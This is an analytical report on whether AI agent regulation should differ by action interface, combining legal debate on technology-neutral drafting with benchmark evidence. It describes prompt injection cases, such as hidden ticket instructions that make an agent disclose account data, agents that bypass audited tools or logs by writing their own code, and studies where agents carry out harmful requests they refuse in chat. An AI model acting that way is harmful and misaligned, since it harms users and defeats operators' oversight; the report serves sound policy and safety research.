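# Should AI regulation distinguish agents by their action interface?

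## What an agent's action interface is

An AI agent is a software system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions, which a language model chooses along the way. These actions can include sending an email, filling in a web form, deleting files or moving a robot arm. An agent's *action interface* is the channel through which it changes something outside itself.

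Agents act mostly through four channels. An agent can call an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send a service defined requests, usually with a key that identifies the caller. It can operate a graphical user interface (GUI), the screen a person would use, by simulating clicks, taps and typing. It can execute code by writing and running programs or shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system. It can also move a machine such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone, and engineers call this kind of agent embodied.

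Agents differ from chatbots in that they can change things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems that had write access to a computer and could choose their own tools. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an agent takes an execution path, and stress that the same agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task. Nobody can therefore be sure beforehand which channel a task will use.

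Existing legal definitions do not distinguish agents by the channel they act through. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act and the OECD definition, which many countries follow, both refer to systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", a phrase that covers acting through a robot as well as through a web form.

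### Switching off the heating

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a partial observation of its surroundings, updates its memory, forms a plan and sends out an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives feedback for the next round. The action interface is where the agent sends out its actions, and it largely determines what form the feedback takes.

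Suppose that on a Friday evening a facilities manager types into a chat window that the office is closed until Monday and the heating should go off. The building has a controller (a small computer that runs the boiler), a control panel with buttons on a screen, and an ordinary switch on the wall of the plant room. The agent could do the job in any of these ways:

| Action interface | What the agent receives | What the agent sends |
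|---|---|---|
| API | A list of possible requests, and the boiler's state as a labelled value | A request to write "off" to the boiler's setting |
| GUI | A screenshot of the control panel | Clicks at the coordinates of "Heating", "Off" and "Confirm" |
| Code execution | Text output and error messages from the controller | A short script that stops the boiler program |
| Machine | Camera images, joint positions, force readings | Arm movements, until a finger presses the switch |

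The boiler goes cold in every case, but the cases differ in who can tell that an agent did it, what record survives and who could have stopped it.

When an agent acts through an **API call**, the controller can check who is calling. Many buildings use BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. Secure BACnet networks already shut out devices without a trusted certificate, but every device inside had equal authority until an addendum from ASHRAE (2024). Under the addendum, reading a temperature normally stays open to all, but writing a control command can require both a proven identity and a permission. The controller finds the permission either in a signed token sent with the request or in its own stored rules. If the identity or the permission is missing, the controller refuses the command before anything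 happens. An older controller may obey any device on the network unless someone has added a list of allowed callers.

The identity is a device number, which does not show whether an AI agent or an ordinary scheduling program sent the command. If both run on the same workstation, their commands arrive under the same number. Commands are not automatically recorded, either. Chipkin's *What the Audit Reporter Object Is* describes the component of the 2024 standard that sends audit notices and the settings that determine which operations it covers. Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* tells operators to check that their device supports audit logs and to select a collection method manually.

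The clicks end in much the same command, but the panel's software sends it to the controller, and the panel can identify the user only by the logged-in account. According to Johnson Controls' *Audit Message and Audit Viewer*, part of the manual for a building-management product, an audit entry includes the application that performed the action and the user associated with it, "for example, the person who changed a setpoint". If the agent works in the facilities manager's session, the log will record the correct account but show the manager's name beside a change the agent made.

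The panel can refuse the account, but that also locks out the manager. The user has finer controls, which Anthropic's instructions for one such agent, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, describe. The Mac operating system first asks the user to let the software read and operate the screen. The agent then needs approval for each app in each session, and the Escape key stops it. The panel's manufacturer controls none of these steps. The agent may also see more than the task requires. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that screenshots expose whatever is visible, including other people's personal data.

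An agent that operates a screen can still identify itself. On the web, whether it does depends on what its developer has built. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could verify, while 6 used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests.

A script running on the controller can bypass the heating application. The operating system records the account and the running process, and it may keep a history of commands. But if the script sets the boiler's output directly, the heating application never handles the command and so doesn't write its usual audit entry. An account with enough rights could also alter the logs afterwards. Whether an action is refused depends on what the operating system lets that account do, and on whether someone has confined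 the script to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same problem in an office, where an agent has an email tool with built-in controls but writes its own function that sends email without them.

A robot could turn off a boiler by pressing a wall switch. The switch works for anyone who presses it. It does not identify the user or keep a log, and unlike a locked door, it cannot block access. Any record comes from the robot's software or a camera in the corridor. This scenario is more realistic than it was a year ago, but there are still easier ways to turn off a boiler. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks by direct motion commands and completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of them. They did far better when a separate, pretrained controller handled the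 movements. A later test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), used a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised for five episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

Three of the four routes reach a physical result without a robot, and this already happens in practice. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which a language model controlled the heating and cooling of a real office building and cut energy use by 47.9 per cent against the baseline. "Embodied" describes the means an agent uses and is a poor guide to whether its actions affect people physically.

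### Text that gives orders

An attacker can also get in through anything in the table's middle column. *Prompt injection* means planting text in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that opens a support ticket and follows instructions hidden in it to disclose account data. Retrieving a ticket and answering a query are each harmless alone, so the violation here lies in the sequence. In the heating case, the planted text might be in a maintenance notice on the control panel, a comment field that the API returns, a file on the controller or a note taped beside the wall switch.

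No interface is immune, since every one returns something for the agent to read. Interfaces differ in how much unvetted material they return at each step, and Arunkumar and colleagues consider the exposure broader for agents that work from screenshots.

### What the action interface is not

The action interface is different from the *user interface*, where a person gives the agent its task, though people often confuse them. In the example, the manager uses the same chat window all four times. The two interfaces also differ in commercial products. Staufer and colleagues sort agents by how users interact with them, and they class ChatGPT Agent as a chat application, but it acts through a browser and a command line on a hosted virtual computer.

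*Autonomy* is also separate from the action interface. Staufer and colleagues grade it from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet both operate websites, but ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to 4 and stops for approval at checkout, while Comet ranges from level 4 to 5 and keeps going once started. Osmond and Jego reject such scales and argue that autonomy begins with a structural change, when a model starts to run in a loop with tools. On either view, a regulator who knows that an agent clicks still doesn't know how closely anyone is watching it. Current browser agents do cluster at the upper levels, but this reflects how companies have designed them.

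*Permissions* are the limits on what the agent may do once it has a channel. An API key can limit its holder to reading temperatures or allow it to shut down every boiler on a campus. Osmond and Jego place much of the real risk in permissions, sandboxing and the code around the model. Permissions also limit agents that work through a screen. Anthropic's agent can view trading platforms but not act on them, can click but not type in a terminal, and has full control of most other apps.

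### Agents that use several interfaces

Many agents in 2026 have several interfaces and switch between them within a task, which makes them harder to classify by interface. Anthropic documents a fixed order of preference for its coding agent. The agent uses a ready-made connector to the service if one exists, then a shell command, then the browser, and it controls the whole screen only if nothing else applies, as with hardware control panels. The manager's request may therefore reach the boiler as an API call or as a series of clicks, depending on whether somebody has installed a connector.

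Other systems let an agent use several channels. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists clicks, shell commands and API calls in one set of actions, together with an "ask user" action for payments and other consequential steps. When the agent asks depends on what the step would do, whichever channel it uses. *CUA-Master* (2026) lets its agent switch between mouse and shell depending on the state of the task. The agent receives screenshots after clicks, and output, errors and execution status after commands, so the form of its own record changes partway through a task.

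Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) went further in *HybridCUA* and trained a model to choose between the screen and the command line. They rewrote stretches of screen-only work as equivalent shell commands, replayed them and kept those that succeeded. These successes are fairly direct evidence that many results can be achieved through either interface. They then rewarded the model for using the command line where it offered a clear advantage and for not using it elsewhere. The trained agent used the command line for 64 per cent of its steps. A developer who can reward a model for choosing the command line could presumably also reward it for avoiding whichever interface a statute regulates more heavily.

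Chen and colleagues' system blurs the categories in another way. The model issues every action as a shell command, and a click is a few lines of Python that move the mouse. Chen and colleagues still count it as a screen action. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) uses "action interface" to mean the format in which a model issues its screen operations, whether as typed function calls or as a program. This report uses a wider meaning, based on what the thing being changed receives. If the control panel receives a click, the interface is the GUI, whatever the model wrote to produce it.

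Code can operate all the other channels. A script can send the API request, move the mouse or drive the motors, and Berman and colleagues let their models move robots by writing a controller program, among other methods. An agent can also execute code through the screen if it has permission to type into a terminal window, and Anthropic's approval prompt labels such apps "Equivalent to shell access". General-purpose models are starting to operate physical machines too. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, both navigated a state motor-vehicle website and painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects that a software update exposing a device's sensors and motors to an agent could be enough to make almost any connected machine one of the agent's tools.

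The terms "GUI agent" and "embodied agent" therefore often fit a single step in an agent's work better than a whole product. A legal drafter who classifies products by interface has to specify how the rule treats a product with more than one.

### Three roles in a rule

If two actions have the same effect, the same permissions and the same human supervision, and differ only in the channel, should the law treat them differently, and in what respect? The answer may depend partly on whether some channels prove more dangerous in practice, but it also depends on what the rule uses the interface for.

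A regulation could require anyone who lets an agent control the heating of an occupied building to record who ordered each change and to make each change reversible.

A rule can use the interface as its **trigger**, the fact that brings an action under the rule. If the duty applied only to agents that operate screens, it would cover the clicks on the panel but not the API call, the script or the robot.

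It can also determine the **content** of the duty. The rule would then cover all four routes but set different requirements for each, such as a sandbox for the script and an emergency stop for the robot.

Or the channel can matter only for **proof**. Everyone must provide the same record and the same reversibility, but the channel affects how they demonstrate it. For the API call, the controller's audit log might be enough if it is switched on. For the clicks, that log would identify the wrong actor, so the operator would also need the agent's own history. For the wall switch, the robot's log may be the only record.

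How much harm a mistake does depends on the role the interface plays in the rule. If the interface determines whether the rule applies, an agent that switches from the panel to a script is no longer covered, and the tenants lose their protection. If it determines what the rule requires, the same switch replaces one set of obligations with another, which may be lighter. If it matters only for proof, the operator still owes the tenants a record and a way to turn the heating back on, but has to find other evidence.

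## What technology-neutral drafting means and why it is disputed

Lawyers call a rule *technology-neutral* if it states a duty or a result without naming the technical means. For example, a rule could require a record of who changed the heating in an occupied building, and require each change to be reversible, without mentioning an API, screen, script or robot. An *interface-specific* rule applies only to certain channels, or sets different requirements for each. European legislators have officially preferred neutral drafting since the late 1990s. Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, found the phrase in an EU text of July 1998 on protecting minors from online content, and in almost every EU proposal on information technology after that.

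It is less clear what the phrase asks of a drafter. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined it as one of several policy one-liners, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that its supporters use it in divergent senses. At least four are in circulation, and each would rule out a different kind of heating law:

| Meaning of "technology-neutral" | A heating rule that fails it |
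|---|---|
| The same result online and offline | Tenants may reverse a change made at the wall switch, but not one made over the network |
| No favour to one technology | Agents must send their commands through BACnet |
| Wording that survives technical change | The log must name the person standing at the control panel |
| Rules on effects instead of means | No agent may click "Off" while people are in the building |

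### Passing one test and failing another

Early defamation cases involving the internet show that a rule can be technology-neutral in one sense but not in another. Some courts applied the ordinary rule for newspaper and television publishers to internet providers, making them fully liable for other people's defamatory posts. The rule favoured no technology, but its results differed because providers, unlike editors who choose what to print, cannot read everything that passes through their machines. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites these cases in discussing Reed's idea of functional equivalence, under which the online rule may look quite different from the offline rule if it achieves the same result.

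The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted the "transfer" of personal data to countries with weak protection. The word isn't specific to any technology, and it plainly covers handing over a disk. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page did not transfer it to the people abroad who could read it. A reader in another country gets the same information either way, so how the rule applied depended on the technology used, even though its wording was neutral.

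Technology neutrality can fail less visibly in radio licensing, because a licence may be neutral while the plan that divides up the spectrum favours some technologies. Since 2009, EU law has generally let licence holders choose their technology, so a company that bought frequencies for second-generation phones can ask to run a fourth-generation network on them. But Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) point out in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that engineers set the channels and the gaps between them with particular technologies in mind, and that this layout largely determines what anyone can deploy.

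### Durability, competition and loopholes

The usual argument for technology-neutral laws is that they last. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so that Congress need not amend it for every new device. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and the Commission can apply it to a new business model without first asking whether its powers cover it. EU telecommunications law used to have separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks. Since 2002, regulators have applied one competition test to all of them, and *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) concludes that this framework has largely kept up with changes in the sector.

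Neutral rules also let firms compete on method. Engineers and economists distinguish a performance standard, such as a limit on radio interference, from a design standard, which prescribes the equipment. Maxwell and Bourreau generally prefer performance standards, because a regulator who prescribes equipment may choose badly and strong companies may lobby for their own equipment. The faster a technology changes, the greater the risk of choosing badly. In the 1990s, Europe imposed one mobile-phone standard, GSM, to create a single market for handsets. Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better.

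People can avoid a rule that names a technology by using a different one. The American company Aereo sent broadcast television to paying subscribers over the internet. US copyright law gives owners control over *public* performances, so Aereo assigned each subscriber a separate antenna and argued that every transmission was private. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo because its service did what a cable company does. An AI developer could avoid an interface-specific rule without extra hardware by training the agent to use a different interface.

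### Who decides what the words mean

The disagreement among the *Aereo* judges illustrates one of four complaints in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016). Justice Breyer, for the majority, looked at what the customer received, while Justice Scalia, dissenting, looked at how the machinery worked and concluded that the subscribers did the transmitting. The statute did not specify which view to take. Greenberg concludes that broad wording makes the outcome depend on the judge's perspective, which a company cannot know when it designs a product. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) sets out the four complaints and replies to them.

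Greenberg also expects the uncertainty to grow as a law ages, because new inventions keep adding doubtful cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such cases the penumbra of a rule, and asked, for example, whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers things like ambulances. Greenberg argues that legislators make the problem worse by assuming that a neutral law needs no updating. He would prefer rules that name the technology, closer to "no skateboards in the park". His proposed copyright statute would list categories of technology and let an agency decide whether a new technology is equivalent to one of them. For most technologies that fit no category, it would require a licence fee set by the agency.

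Linford accepts much of this criticism but doubts that listing specific categories would solve the problem. Someone still has to decide whether a hoverboard is a skateboard, and a statute with ten categories has ten uncertain boundaries where the general rule had one. A list also doesn't settle whether to classify a technology by its machinery or by its result. An agent that clicks by running Python code would raise the same problem, because a judge could call this code execution based on the machinery or a click based on what the application received. Linford would rather have courts state which perspective they are using. Drafters could do the same in a statute's definitions.

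Engineers have to interpret a vague rule before any court does. If a law requires heating changes to be "reversible", an engineer must decide whether an undo button is enough or whether tenants must be able to restore the heating when the network is down. Maxwell and Bourreau concede that performance standards can leave companies, especially small ones, "guessing", and that regulators may find compliance expensive to verify. They also accept that a performance standard may be the wrong choice for something as dangerous as a nuclear power plant. To reduce the guessing, they suggest listing technologies that satisfy the rule while still allowing others. Such a list would help the engineer, although in practice a cautious company may use only the listed technologies.

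### Assumptions about old technology

Reed's study of unintended consequences is more troubling for supporters of neutrality, because the laws he examined were mostly neutral. In four EU directives, on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money, he found almost no provisions that required or excluded a particular technology. The directives still aged badly, because each wrote into law a set of assumptions about who uses the technology and how, which Reed calls an embedded business model.

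Data protection law was based on the computing of the 1970s, when an organisation had perhaps one computer, kept its files in one place and gave only a few technicians access to them. The 1995 Directive therefore placed its duties on a "controller" who decides why and how to process personal data. Reed observes that this definition, applied strictly to a modern university, would make almost every academic with a spreadsheet of student marks a controller. The electronic money directive assumed that customers would hold digital coins on a chip card or a computer. PayPal, which became the largest payment service outside the banks, instead moved balances between accounts on its own books.

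Single words can also carry such assumptions. *Achieving Technological Neutrality in Drafting Legislation* (Lawn 2014), by a parliamentary drafter in Western Australia, lists "document", "written", "signature" and "sealed" among the terms that seem to presuppose paper. A heating rule could have the same problem. "The log shall identify the user who made the change" mentions no interface, but it assumes that the person who logged in also made the change. If an agent makes the change by clicking in the manager's session, the building's owner can comply fully with the rule and still record the wrong name.

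Reed does not reject such pictures altogether, since a drafter needs some idea of the conduct to be regulated. Britain's Partnership Act of 1890 contains one and has caused little trouble, because partnerships had settled into a stable form by the time Parliament defined them. Legislators tend to regulate information technology much earlier, before anyone knows how people will use it. Agents that choose between a connector, a shell and a browser mid-task are still at that early stage. This is a reason to be wary both of rules that name a channel and of neutral rules that are implicitly based on one.

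Greenberg goes further and calls neutrality a pretence, arguing that extending old copyright rules to every new device protects the businesses those rules suited and assumes that the costs and benefits will be the same. Linford replies that Congress meant to protect authors against new technologies and applied the rule to all of them alike. A law can treat technologies equally without being neutral between the interests at stake. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, defends the principle on different grounds, arguing that copyright law must be able to change with technology to keep serving its purpose. This answers the objection that neutral rules preserve outdated arrangements, but it gives up much of the claim that they rarely need updating.

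### When a neutral law needs a specific rule

Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, argue that technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting can depend on each other. They separate three objectives behind calls for neutrality. The *innovation* objective is to keep legal rules from favouring or penalising particular designs in ways that would stifle new ones. The *sustainability* objective is to write law abstractly enough that it does not date too soon. The *compensation* objective is to add technology-specific law where a particular design threatens the substance of a human right. In their account, technology is never neutral, so a law that treats all designs alike may protect people less against some of them. They test the objectives on the EU's cookie Directive of 2009, a rule prompted by the small files that websites store on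 visitors' devices.

In the heating case, a general duty to record who ordered each change protects the tenants less when the agent works through the manager's account. An additional rule requiring screen-operating agents to identify themselves in the log would be interface-specific, but it would give the tenants the protection they already have when the agent uses an API with its own identity. The objectives can still conflict, because the extra rule burdens one design and may become pointless once control panels can recognise agents.

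Koops describes this conflict as a trade-off between a law's sustainability and legal certainty, and offers a way to manage it. Parliament writes the general duty, lower-level rules give concrete instructions for the technology of the day, and somebody reviews them periodically. The arrangement relies on those reviews taking place. How much detail to include depends, among other things, on the purpose of the law, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need to know where they stand.

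In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American legal scholar Paul Ohm makes a democratic case for laws that name specific technologies. According to Ojanen, Ohm often prefers such laws because they bring the subject back before the legislature more regularly. For example, if a statute lets the police tap telephones, they must ask for new powers before they can intercept another kind of communication. A technology-neutral statute extends their powers to new technologies without another vote.

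Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, draws the opposite lesson from the same field. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 protects Americans' communications and sets the conditions under which police may obtain them. Forty years of technical change have left gaps and inconsistencies in the Act, and Cooper wants technology-neutral rules to close them. Congress evidently does not update outdated wording promptly. Linford makes a similar point about copyright, where it is hard to get Congress to act and industries have often obtained narrow provisions that almost nobody else can use.

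Ohm's argument applies poorly to most duties on AI agents, because those duties would be protections. When a protection expires with the technology it names, citizens are exposed until the legislature acts, whereas the expiry of a police power leaves them safer in the meantime. The argument fits better where a law permits the state, or an agent's operator, to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

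### Neutrality in the EU AI Act

Ojanen's article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* examines whether technology neutrality will keep the EU AI Act from going out of date. It compares nine documents that invoke neutrality or future-proofing, including the draft and final Act, a paper by three governments, and statements from industry and civil society. Much of the Act is neutral in that it regulates uses and effects. Its definition of an AI system covers both machine learning and logic-based methods, and its main duties apply to systems used in sensitive areas such as education and law enforcement, regardless of how those systems work.

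The EU AI Act departs most clearly from technology neutrality in its rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. The Commission's 2021 draft did not consider these models, and the omission became apparent as ChatGPT spread from late 2022. The final Act requires their providers to supply, among other things, technical documentation and a summary of the training data. It adds stricter duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting, for models that it presumes to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. France, Germany and Italy objected during the negotiations that a two-tier scheme would regulate the technology instead of its applications, and industry groups agreed.

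Ojanen grants that these provisions partly violate neutrality, but finds that they made the Act more future-proof, since it would have been severely outdated without them. The draft had much the same flaw that Reed found in the older directives. Its definition of AI was broad enough, but its duties depended on each system having an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A technology-specific rule fixed this by widening the law's coverage, contrary to the common view that such rules cover too little. It could do so because it supplemented the general rules rather than replacing them. The threshold measures the computation used in training, not the channel through which an agent acts.

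The neutral parts also have drawbacks. The Act states requirements such as "robustness" and "human oversight" in general terms and leaves the details to European standards bodies in which industry has a large say. Ojanen fears that private committees will end up settling political questions about acceptable risk. Civil society groups and companies can also both support neutrality while disagreeing about what the Act should cover, because the groups want a law broad enough to reach future systems and the companies want one that does not regulate future products.

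Documents of this kind show how people argue about neutrality, but they are weak evidence of whether the Act will last. Ojanen accepts that this will depend on enforcement. The computing threshold will be an early test, because a fixed number can quickly become outdated. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which amends technical details without a new law. That makes the specific rule easier to keep current, but it also removes the occasion for a new parliamentary debate, and Ohm wanted specific rules because they would prompt such debates.

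## Whether the interface predicts the harm

The EU AI Act's computing threshold treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. A law could treat the action interface the same way and set stricter rules for agents that operate screens or execute code, on the grounds that they do more harm. Risk would justify such a category only if knowing the interface helps a regulator predict harm even when the task, the agent's permissions and the underlying model are already known. Agents that execute code might do more harm only because they are given riskier tasks or broader permissions.

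The cleanest test is a controlled comparison, in which researchers give the same model the same task and the same permissions and change only the interface. They also need something to count. "Harm" is too broad for that, so it helps to divide the risk into parts:

| Part of the risk | What a study can count | In the heating example |
|---|---|---|
| Task errors | Tasks that end in the wrong state | The agent turns off the wrong boiler |
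| Exposure to prompt injection | Attacks that succeed | A planted notice makes the agent disable the frost alarm |
| Willingness to carry out harmful requests | Harmful requests the agent acts on | The agent helps a landlord freeze out a tenant |
| Speed and scale | Time and steps per task | Forty boilers go off before anyone notices |
| Reversibility | Mistakes that nobody can undo | The agent deletes the heating schedule, and there is no copy |
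| Identification and logging | Actions that someone can trace to the agent | The log names the manager |

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of task errors and speed. The evidence on the other parts is less direct.

### Task errors

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) rated API agents as generally more reliable because API requests are well defined, while a GUI agent has to interpret a picture whose layout may change. This rating was an expectation rather than a measurement, but early results were consistent with it. In *Programming with Pixels* (2025), three models that did software engineering through the screen alone scored about 1 to 10 per cent.

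The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, took tasks from four research competitions, two on navigating simulated buildings and two on marking out objects in 3D scans and videos. They gave the same Gemini Flash model the same operations, either as on-screen controls (a GUI) or as a text API. With the GUI, the model scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in two competitions and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the other two, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

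Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran a larger comparison on ordinary office and design software. Their 440 tasks covered 18 applications and included renaming audio tracks and editing slides. Every agent received the same goal and starting state, and a program checked the result. Some agents could only click and type. Others could only use a prepared library of commands for each application and were not allowed to edit the files directly, which makes their channel closer to an API than to free code execution. Three models worked both ways:

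| Model | Tasks completed through the GUI | Tasks completed through the command library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

These figures overstate how reliable clicking is compared with using commands, because the command library was incomplete. Even an agent that used it perfectly could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the individual checks. When the researchers filled the gaps, the best command agent, GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2 to 69.3 per cent, ahead of every GUI agent. They used the checks to identify the gaps, so 69.3 per cent is an upper limit. Still, most of the difference between clicking and commands came from what the command library contained. The choice of model also mattered, since GUI agents ranged from 19.3 to 59.1 per cent on the same tasks.

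*OpenComputer* (2026) found a smaller gap when it kept only the 343 tasks that suit a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0 per cent of them through the screen and 67.2 per cent through commands. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues adapted their tasks from the same collection, so this is not independent confirmation.

The interface seems to affect which mistakes an agent makes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed command runs and 80 failed GUI runs. Commands that were missing or did not work as documented caused 93.8 per cent of the command failures. A wrong or unfinished sequence of steps caused 61.3 per cent of the GUI failures, and the rest came from failing to find the right control. Command agents also sometimes created the right object under the wrong identifier. By analogy, a GUI agent might leave the heating on because it never clicked "Confirm", while a command agent might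 switch off boiler 12 instead of boiler 21. The second mistake is worse for the tenants, but the researchers did not grade how harmful the failures were.

### Harmful requests

Developers mostly use conversations to train models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) compares how chatbots and browser agents respond when asked to do the same 100 harmful tasks. GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of them as a chatbot and 74 per cent as a browser agent.

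Newer models still show such a drop. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put one set of harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When the researchers gave the models software tools and told them to act, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94.1 to 9.6 per cent.

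The researchers then added the changes one at a time to find the cause. Telling a model that it was an agent made little consistent difference. Listing the available tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in words. The models still detected harm, since their internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools available, a request had to register as more harmful before they refused.

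*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested only requests that a model had already refused in chat. With tools available, between 10 and 52 per cent of these led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Compared with neutral instructions, a safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) cut the figure for Gemma from 25 to 3 per cent, but for Qwen only from 63 to 39. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found that rewording the system prompt changed results in six frontier models, moving the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points.

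All these studies compare talking with acting. They are good evidence that a regulator can learn little about an agent from a safety test in chat, and they may justify different rules for agents and chatbots. They do not show that one action interface is worse than another. Kumar and colleagues' agents worked in a browser and Rodríguez and colleagues' models issued structured tool calls, and both refused less than they did in chat. The two studies used different models and requests, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable. Nobody appears to have put the same harmful requests to one model through an API, a screen and a command line. *MCPWorld* (2025) provides a design for such a test. It gave one model 201 ordinary tasks with GUI tools, with API-style tools and with both, and repeated each task three times.

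Part of the drop in refusals comes from the software around the model. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, started with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the components of a web agent step by step. The chatbot clearly refused all of the harmful requests. Putting the user's goal into the system prompt lowered clear refusals to 93.3 per cent. Making the model choose one action at a time lowered them to 73.3 per cent, and adding a running history of pages and actions lowered them to 53.3 per cent. An agent that uses an API or a shell can have all of these features. The test used only ten requests, tried three times each, so the first decrease amounts to two runs out of thirty. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

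Harm rates vary at least as widely among agents that use the same interface. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave screen-operating agents 600 office tasks in which every page was harmless alone but the combination was not. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose open-weight and other flagship models took harmful actions of this kind in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs, while the proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6 per cent. Some of those low rates reflect agents that did little. The lowest, 0.2 per cent, belongs to a configuration that ran out of steps in 93 per cent of these runs. But another configuration of the same model had a harm rate of 3.6 per cent and finished 83.6 per cent of the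 harmless versions of the tasks. Knowing only that these agents operated a screen would have told a regulator almost nothing about their risk of causing this kind of harm.

SEAM raises the possibility that agents give less weight to facts they read on a screen, which would favour an interface distinction. When the user's instruction stated the danger in a sentence, the general-purpose models' rates of harmful action fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 per cent. An API could return the temperature and the medical advice in one labelled record, which might make the conflict harder to miss, but SEAM tested only screens.

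### Prompt injection

The strongest evidence for an interface category comes from tests of prompt injection. Anthropic tests its models separately for coding, "computer use" (operating a whole desktop) and browser use, and publishes the results in each model's system card, or safety report. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without additional safeguards. Against an agent operating a GUI, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent.

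Anthropic's card lists the tests under "adaptive attackers", which adjust to their target, so the attacks on the two systems probably differed along with the tasks and surroundings. VentureBeat presents them as the same attack. The comparison shows that Opus 4.6 was much safer in one product setting than in another, but it doesn't show whether the interface was the reason.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later figures, makes it possible to compare models and safeguards:

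| Model | Desktop, single attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The desktop and browser rates are not directly comparable, because the desktop column gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, while the browser columns count test cases out of 148. In the browser, safeguards cut the rate more than tenfold for the two older models, and a stronger model's rate was close to zero even without safeguards. A rule written in early 2026 that singled out browser agents because of the 80 per cent figure would have been based on a result specific to Opus 4.6.

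According to VentureBeat, attacks on the browser agent with Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards were applied. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The earlier gap between interfaces may therefore persist in weaker or cheaper models after it has closed in the best ones.

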